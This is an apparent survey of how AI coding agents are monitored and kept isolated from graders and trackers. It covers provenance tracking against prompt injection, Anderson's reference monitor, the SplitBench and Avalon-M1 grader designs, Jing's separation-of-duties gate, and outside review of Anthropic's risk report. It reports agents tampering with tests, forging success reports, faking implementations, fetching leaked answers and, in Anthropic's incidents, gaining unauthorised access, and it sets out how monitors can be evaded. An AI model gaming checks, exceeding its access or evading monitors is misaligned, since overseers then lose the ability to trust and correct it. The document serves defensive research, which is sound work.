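The tool runs a recorded call through a model again and measures how much attention the output pays to each input. Attention is the mechanism most language models use to move information from one part of a text to another. A model can attend to text without using it, so the tool learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate real use. When set to miss about 1% of the real influences, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels and took 0.2 seconds or less per call.

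That is only about 5% to 9% of all labels, because most inputs do affect the output. Better tracking therefore wouldn't raise the verdict on the date function, which does depend on the agent's code. The 1% miss rate is also an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones Xu and colleagues used to calibrate the tool. An agent trying to evade the tracker would probably make calls that don't resemble them.

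### Influence that leaves no copy

A provenance label can follow a value that a program copies, but copying isn't the only way an input can affect an agent. A sentence in a web page can change which tool the agent uses even if none of the sentence's words appear in the tool call.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 test scenarios for agents, 40 of which involve this kind of influence. Its auditing tool, NeuroTaint, analyses the log of a finished run. It replaces the suspect text with something neutral and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. It detected the influence in 37 of the 40 cases, compared with 17 for a label-based baseline modelled on FIDES.

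The comparison probably understates what FIDES can do. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the twenty agent frameworks, which suggests it wasn't working there. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it also treats every action as untrusted once the planner has read untrusted text, regardless of how the text influenced the planner. A weakness of NeuroTaint is that it relies on one model's prediction of what another model would have done.

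The designer of a tracker must choose between distrusting everything that follows an untrusted input, which blocks a lot of legitimate work, and tracking the input's influence more finely, which misses some of that influence. Neither approach helps with a goal the agent acquired in training, because the goal didn't arrive in a message the tracker could label. The designer also can't rely on a reviewing model to report what it based its verdict on, since the models in *Hearsay* greatly overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent.

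### Mistaken endorsements

Since labels spread and most verdicts need an endorsement, the security of the whole system depends heavily on who endorses what.

Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but it also covers any malicious task among them. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and stop an action that came from an attack. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

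Automatic endorsements can also go wrong. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer as fairly safe because it carries so little information. But a grader's pass or fail is also a single bit, and it decides whether the company releases the code, so limiting the size of an answer doesn't protect a verdict. Whether the verdict can be trusted depends on how the trusted step reached it, so the harness should record which check that step ran, on which version of the files, and what the endorsement allows. An endorsement that the function passed the developer's tests shouldn't also make the agent's report trustworthy.

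### A tracker the agent can't reach

Biba's report lists three requirements for any program that enforces such rules. It must check every access, it must be impossible to change without authority, and its builders must be able to prove that it behaves correctly. MITRE was designing for military mainframes, but the requirements also apply to a tracker for AI agents.

The runtime systems have trouble meeting the first requirement when the agent has a shell. CaMeL's interpreter can track a value through its own restricted language, but a shell command may run a script that combines dozens of files, and the interpreter has access only to the command and its output. Labels can also disappear between sessions. In one example from Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory and uses it in a report days later. A tracker that lasts only one session would by then have lost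 the record of where the forecast came from. A coding agent probably needs both kinds of tracking, with the kernel tracking files and processes and the runtime tracking what enters the model's context.

Proving correct behaviour is also difficult. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

How well the tracker resists tampering depends on where it runs and where it keeps its labels. If the labels are in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can give its own report the same label as the operator's input, and the tracker will then apply its rules correctly to a false label. Moving the tracker into the kernel helps only while the agent lacks administrator rights on that machine.

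## Separate trust domains: keeping monitors out of the agent's reach

A tracker has to run somewhere the agent can't write, so that the agent can't change its labels. Every other monitor needs the same separation, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Anderson's reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already set out the three requirements that Biba's report lists. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly protected its computers by keeping outsiders out, which does nothing against a legitimate user who writes hostile programs. An agent with shell access is in much the same position as that user.

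Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks attempts to use programs, files or devices against a list of what each user may do. It must check every attempt, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Any programs exempt from its checks become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.

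The panel's example of failure was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For jobs such as input and output, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement turned off. Security therefore depended on 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check.

Most actions never reach Claude Code's classifier, so it doesn't meet the first requirement. No gate built from a large language model meets the third. The deny rules in the harness and the operating system's sandbox come closer to meeting the requirements. A model can still make useful judgements within limits that a small conventional program enforces, but the model shouldn't be the only thing enforcing those limits.

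Anderson also warns about a kind of evidence that AI companies now rely on heavily. When a team of testers attacks a system and fails, all anyone can conclude is that its security is unknown. (None of the teams the panel knew of had failed.)

Engineers usually address these requirements with privilege separation. They divide a program so that the parts exposed to hostile input have few rights, and a small part that does little else holds the powerful rights. In an oversight system, the agent, the environment that runs its code and the monitor would each have only the access they need.

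### Monitoring from outside a virtual machine

A monitor on the same machine as the agent can see a great deal but is easy to attack. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) addresses this problem for intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of a break-in. An intruder who takes over a computer can disable a detector that runs on it. A detector elsewhere on the network is safer, but it sees only the computer's traffic.

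They put the monitored computer in a virtual machine and ran the detector outside it. The detector works through the hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor can read all of the virtual machine's memory and storage and intercept some of its operations, but software inside the virtual machine can't change the hypervisor. When a detector crashes on an ordinary computer, the computer usually keeps running unmonitored. Here, the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine until the detector restarts.

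Garfinkel and Rosenblum trusted the hypervisor partly because it is simple. Two research hypervisors of the time had about 30,000 lines of code each, far fewer than an operating system has. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's models have found ways out of hardened virtual machines.

A detector watching from outside reads memory pages and processor registers, but its rules are about files and programs. It must use the layout of the operating system's data in memory to work out, for example, which programs are running. An intruder who changes that layout can mislead it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum accept that the detector may then miss things, but they want this to be the only harm. The detector should therefore treat everything it reads from the virtual machine as possibly hostile, including data designed to crash it.

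Agents make this problem harder. A detector might correctly work out that a process changed one line of the date function's tests, but it couldn't tell from the machine's memory layout whether the agent had loosened a test or fixed a typo. That depends on what the line means and what the developer asked for. A log of the model's messages, like the one in *Hearsay*, would help.

### Six ways for a grader to fail

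Separation is especially hard for graders, because they usually have to run the agent's code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known failures of benchmark graders into six classes.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests | Keeping the answers off every machine that runs the agent's code |
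| Forged observations | The grader believes a report of success that the agent's code produced | Working out the verdict from the outputs instead |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The agent changes the tests or something they depend on | Moving only the agent's own work to a fresh environment |
| Cross-case interference | One test leaves something behind that changes another test's result | Running each test in a new environment |
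| Malicious evidence | The agent's code returns output that breaks the program reading it | Accepting only short values in a fixed format |
| Access-policy misuse | The agent reaches a service it doesn't need, or misuses one it does | Restricting the network, though this helps only in part |

Moving the tests to another machine solves only some of these problems. Houlamy and colleagues cite an earlier project that put the tests in a separate, clean container and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker, which could read the grading code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts, because the agent's code ran in the same place where the grader computed its verdict.

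### Where SplitBench keeps the answers

Their own system, SplitBench, therefore uses three places. In one task, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The agent works in its own environment. When it has stopped, SplitBench copies the files the agent changed, but only those in the folders meant for its work, into a fresh copy of the original environment.

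There, a small program called an adapter runs the agent's new version of the language on the expression and reports the output. The adapter doesn't have the right answer. A third component, the Oracle, compares the output with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes.

SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over the test environment and replace the adapter. Even then, the code has to return "ace" to pass. It first receives the expression in an environment with no network connection and no copy of the answer, and SplitBench destroys that environment when the test ends. A false message that all the tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle doesn't use such messages (with one exception, described below).

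The adapter's reply must be a single value in a fixed format and under a size limit. If the adapter crashes, takes too long or returns something malformed, the agent fails that test. Only the hidden test data and a random number, which the operator chooses for each run, must stay secret. The Oracle uses this number to generate any random test inputs, so an agent that has read all the grading code still can't predict them.

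### What SplitBench accepted and rejected

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. Coding agents rewrote the grading for a median of about $10 per task. Of the 22 remaining tasks, 14 need something the design doesn't support, such as a server that keeps running, special privileges or a speed target.

The conversion changed few ordinary results. Two coding agents, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, attempted the tasks. The original graders and SplitBench then graded the same files, and their results matched in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader wrongly counted crashed tests as passed. In twelve others, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores. The comparisons leave out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two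 conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement rate to 98.2%.

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected all its attacks. The original graders' result is more informative, because people use those graders to compare models and over half of the attacks worked on them.

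In a harder test afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each converted task without solving it, once knowing only the design and once with all the grading code except the answers. SplitBench rejected 84% of the completed attempts in the first case and 75% in the second. The table shows why the others passed.

| Why the attempt passed | Knew the design | Also had the grading code |
|---|---|---|
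| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |
| All passes | 22 of 139 | 42 of 168 |

Any grader using the same tests would have produced most of these passes. One task, for example, asks for a count, and its test accepts any file that contains the right number. The original graders also passed 40 of the 47 attempts that exploited weak tests. Separation prevents the agent from interfering with a test but doesn't correct weaknesses in the test itself.

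The faked implementations expose a different limit of the Oracle, which has access only to what the agent's code returns, not to how the code produced it. In one case, the agent was supposed to add statistical functions to a library, but its code called another library that already had them.

The last row of the table doesn't cover the underlying isolation. The researchers told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the programs that control its network access, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. Those safeguards still blocked 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench runs on Docker, whose containers all share one operating system kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel could defeat every boundary at once. Anderson's warning about failed attacks applies here too.

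SplitBench also makes an exception to the rule about reports of success. For 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, it accepts the original test program's own report on regression tests, which check that old features still work. There can be thousands of these tests, and converting them all would have been impractical. An agent still has to return the right values for the new feature, but it could break an old one and hide the damage.

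### Why a sandbox can't vouch for itself

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problems from training a model rather than testing one. The team trained groups of up to nine agents on 147 sets of tasks. Training rewards whatever scores well, so it tends to expose flaws in a grader. The team merged 305 fixes in 114 of the task repositories, though many of them repaired broken tasks or crashes and were unrelated to cheating.

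The agents in a group share a command line with administrator rights inside a sandbox, so they can rewrite almost any file there, including the tools a grader might use. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. They keep the reference answers on a server outside it, add the hidden tests only when the agents submit their work, and enforce the network rules with an outside proxy.

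Checking the sandbox from inside would be circular. Suppose the grader needs to check whether the agents have altered a compiler. It could compute the compiler's digest in the sandbox, but the agents may have replaced the program that computes digests. Uploading a clean copy of that program wouldn't solve the problem, because the agents control the command line that starts it.

The server outside the sandbox requests a list of the important files and compares it with one made before the agents began. The list includes the time at which the operating system last recorded a change to each file. The agents can't reset this time as they could an ordinary timestamp, because that would require control of the clock, which they don't have in the sandbox. But tools inside the sandbox produce the list, so an agent that replaced several of them together might be able to hide its changes. Zarov and colleagues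 haven't seen this happen, and they expect that their log of tool calls, which is kept outside the sandbox, would reveal it.

They considered moving all building and grading to the server, which would make tampering in the sandbox irrelevant. They decided against it because the agents' code would then run next to the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that every session shares. SplitBench avoids this by using a third environment that holds neither the agent nor the answers. This requires a new environment for every test and a rewritten grader for every task. Ten dollars a task is cheap for a benchmark, but all those environments would probably add noticeably to the cost of a training run with tens of thousands of sessions every few days.

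Training also changes how errors should be handled. SplitBench counts most errors as failures, which is sensible when testing a model. In training, though, a zero caused by a fault teaches the model that good work was bad. But if errors cancel the grade, an agent that expects a poor score can benefit by causing an error. Zarov and colleagues chose to continue grading when the extra confinement for submitted programs fails, and to note the failure in the result.

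One danger of that choice is that the confinement can fail unnoticed. Here it had never worked, and for some time the grader ran the agents' programs with full rights in the sandbox without raising an alarm. The team discovered this when a server that the agents were supposed to write in Rust turned out to be running a Python server. Builders need to test that confinement is active as well as that it is strong.

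The trusted side also sent agents some form of the reference answer in 60 of the task sets, mostly in feedback and error messages. When the team closed one route to the answers, agents often found another. After the team removed the official fixes from the version history of one set of programming tasks, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched them from a public code-hosting site. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The repairs that lasted fixed the underlying weakness, for instance by generating new test programs for each submission so that a stored table of answers was useless.

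### How much the sandbox adds to the gate

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured separation for an agent's actions instead of its finished work. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. In Jing's system, a planner proposes actions, a gate checks them, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. Each approval works once and only for the exact bytes the gate checked.

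The test set has 313 cases, including 117 working attempts to get a dangerous command past the gate by expressing it in an unusual way.

| Setup | Disguised dangerous commands allowed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% |

The last step is probably the most useful result, because only the sandbox changed. A command can name a protected file in many ways, and a gate that reads commands will miss some of them. The sandbox acts when the command tries to change the file, whatever name the command used. Checking the bytes just before execution did nothing against disguised commands, but with that check the system blocked 90.3% of changes made after approval, up from 61.3%.

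The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the commands for real, 66 tested the sandbox, and five of those (7.6%) took effect. The close match is a coincidence, since none of these five was among the five that the simulation had predicted. One of them exposed a gap that the simulation had missed. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace only on the drive that held the workspace, so the agent could delete a file on another drive. Running commands with and without the sandbox gives better evidence of its value. Of the 88 that Jing ran both ways, the sandbox stopped 45 that otherwise took effect, and none took effect only with the sandbox.

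The full system also refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed writing in fewer folders than the gate did, so giving both the same list of allowed folders should prevent many of these refusals.

Jing's log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once, and no hash chain would have revealed the loss. It lost 9.7% of records with two programs and 31.3% with eight. Making each program wait its turn fixed this, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Tests uncovered this fault and three others, all of which design review missed. One bug made the gate refuse requests it should have handled, which made the system look safer than it was. Jing designed both the system and the test cases, and used a single Windows machine, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

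### Services and passwords that join domains again

A monitor can run on a separate machine and still be in the same trust domain as the agent. A grader, for example, might install its test library from a package server that the agent can write to. To check for this, a builder can list everything that can change the monitor's code, settings or stored data, then everything that can change those things, and continue until the list stops growing. If the agent is on the list, the monitor is not in a separate trust domain.

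OpenAI's package mirror, which used shared credentials, connected runs that were supposed to be separate. Passwords can also connect an agent to its monitors, as the exposed credentials for OpenAI's security sensors showed.

SplitBench reduces this risk by keeping credentials away from the agent. A relay adds them to the agent's model requests and forwards those requests to the model provider. By default, it forwards only model requests, because the same account might also offer file storage, where one run could leave notes for the next. A proxy controls the agent's other network access, but it can only allow or block a whole site, so if the task requires a package server, the agent can use everything that server offers.

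Zarov and colleagues' proxy is more precise. It looks inside the encrypted connection, so it can allow access to only one part of a site, or allow reading but not writing. They needed this because public package servers also distributed later versions of the projects in some tasks, and those versions included the answers. But the proxy now reads all of the agent's traffic and applies a long list of rules, so it requires more trust and is harder to check completely.

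### Monitors still have to read what the agent writes

Even a monitor isolated from the agent reads some data that comes from the agent. One of the converted graders in SplitBench used a number from the agent's output to set how much memory it reserved. A huge number could have exhausted the host machine's memory, even though the agent had no access to that machine. A reviewing agent noticed the flaw, and the researchers then set a memory limit on every Oracle.

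Fixed formats and size limits work well when the monitor needs a number or a short string. A reviewer that reads a transcript can't restrict its input this way, because the transcript consists largely of the agent's own words. Houlamy and colleagues keep a trusted record of every request to the model so that people or other models can look for cheating. This review would probably catch the faked implementations, but they don't let it change a score automatically, since text in the transcript could mislead the reviewer. That is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, but a company that runs millions of agent sessions can't have a person confirm every finding.

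### The same builders and the same models

Anderson's panel pointed out that a reference monitor is only as reliable as the people who build and maintain it. Any of them could leave a hidden way in, so the panel wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment. The panel also left several things out of the concept, such as identifying users correctly, guarding the machines and having hardware that works.

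Agents now do some of this building. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote SplitBench's conversions, reviewed them and later attacked them. The reviewer had no part in writing the conversion it judged, and it raised problems with 173 of the 180 before approving them, so the review was clearly useful. But it approved one grader whose code contained the expected answer in a comment, and another that didn't grade the server the agent was supposed to set up. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have seen both mistakes. The model may have overlooked the same things as writer and reviewer, although two errors are too few to tell. Using a model from another company as the reviewer would be an easy precaution.

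Shared infrastructure can also make a barrier fail in many places at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

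The monitoring also had a gap, because a monitor can't detect problems in transcripts it doesn't receive. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the companies' claims about them. The fourth case was in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

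### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about how AI companies separate monitors from agents comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's sandboxes, the classifiers that block actions and the monitoring of transcripts afterwards. It also discloses an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's outline of the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

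Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

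Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to take Anthropic's word for how the monitoring works. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers cannot see the withheld examples, so they have to trust the reviewers' account of them.

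Outside reviewers face a tradeoff similar to the one in Garfinkel and Rosenblum's work on detectors, since they can see more from inside but stay independent more easily from a distance. Anthropic has since let METR come closer. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November. Anthropic could still remove confidential details, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on them.

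That review was about AI systems that do AI research, so it doesn't establish how good the monitoring is. Records could still be omitted even with closer access, since the transcripts come from Anthropic's own systems. But with that access, METR could plant harmless test incidents without telling the monitoring team and count how many raise an alert.
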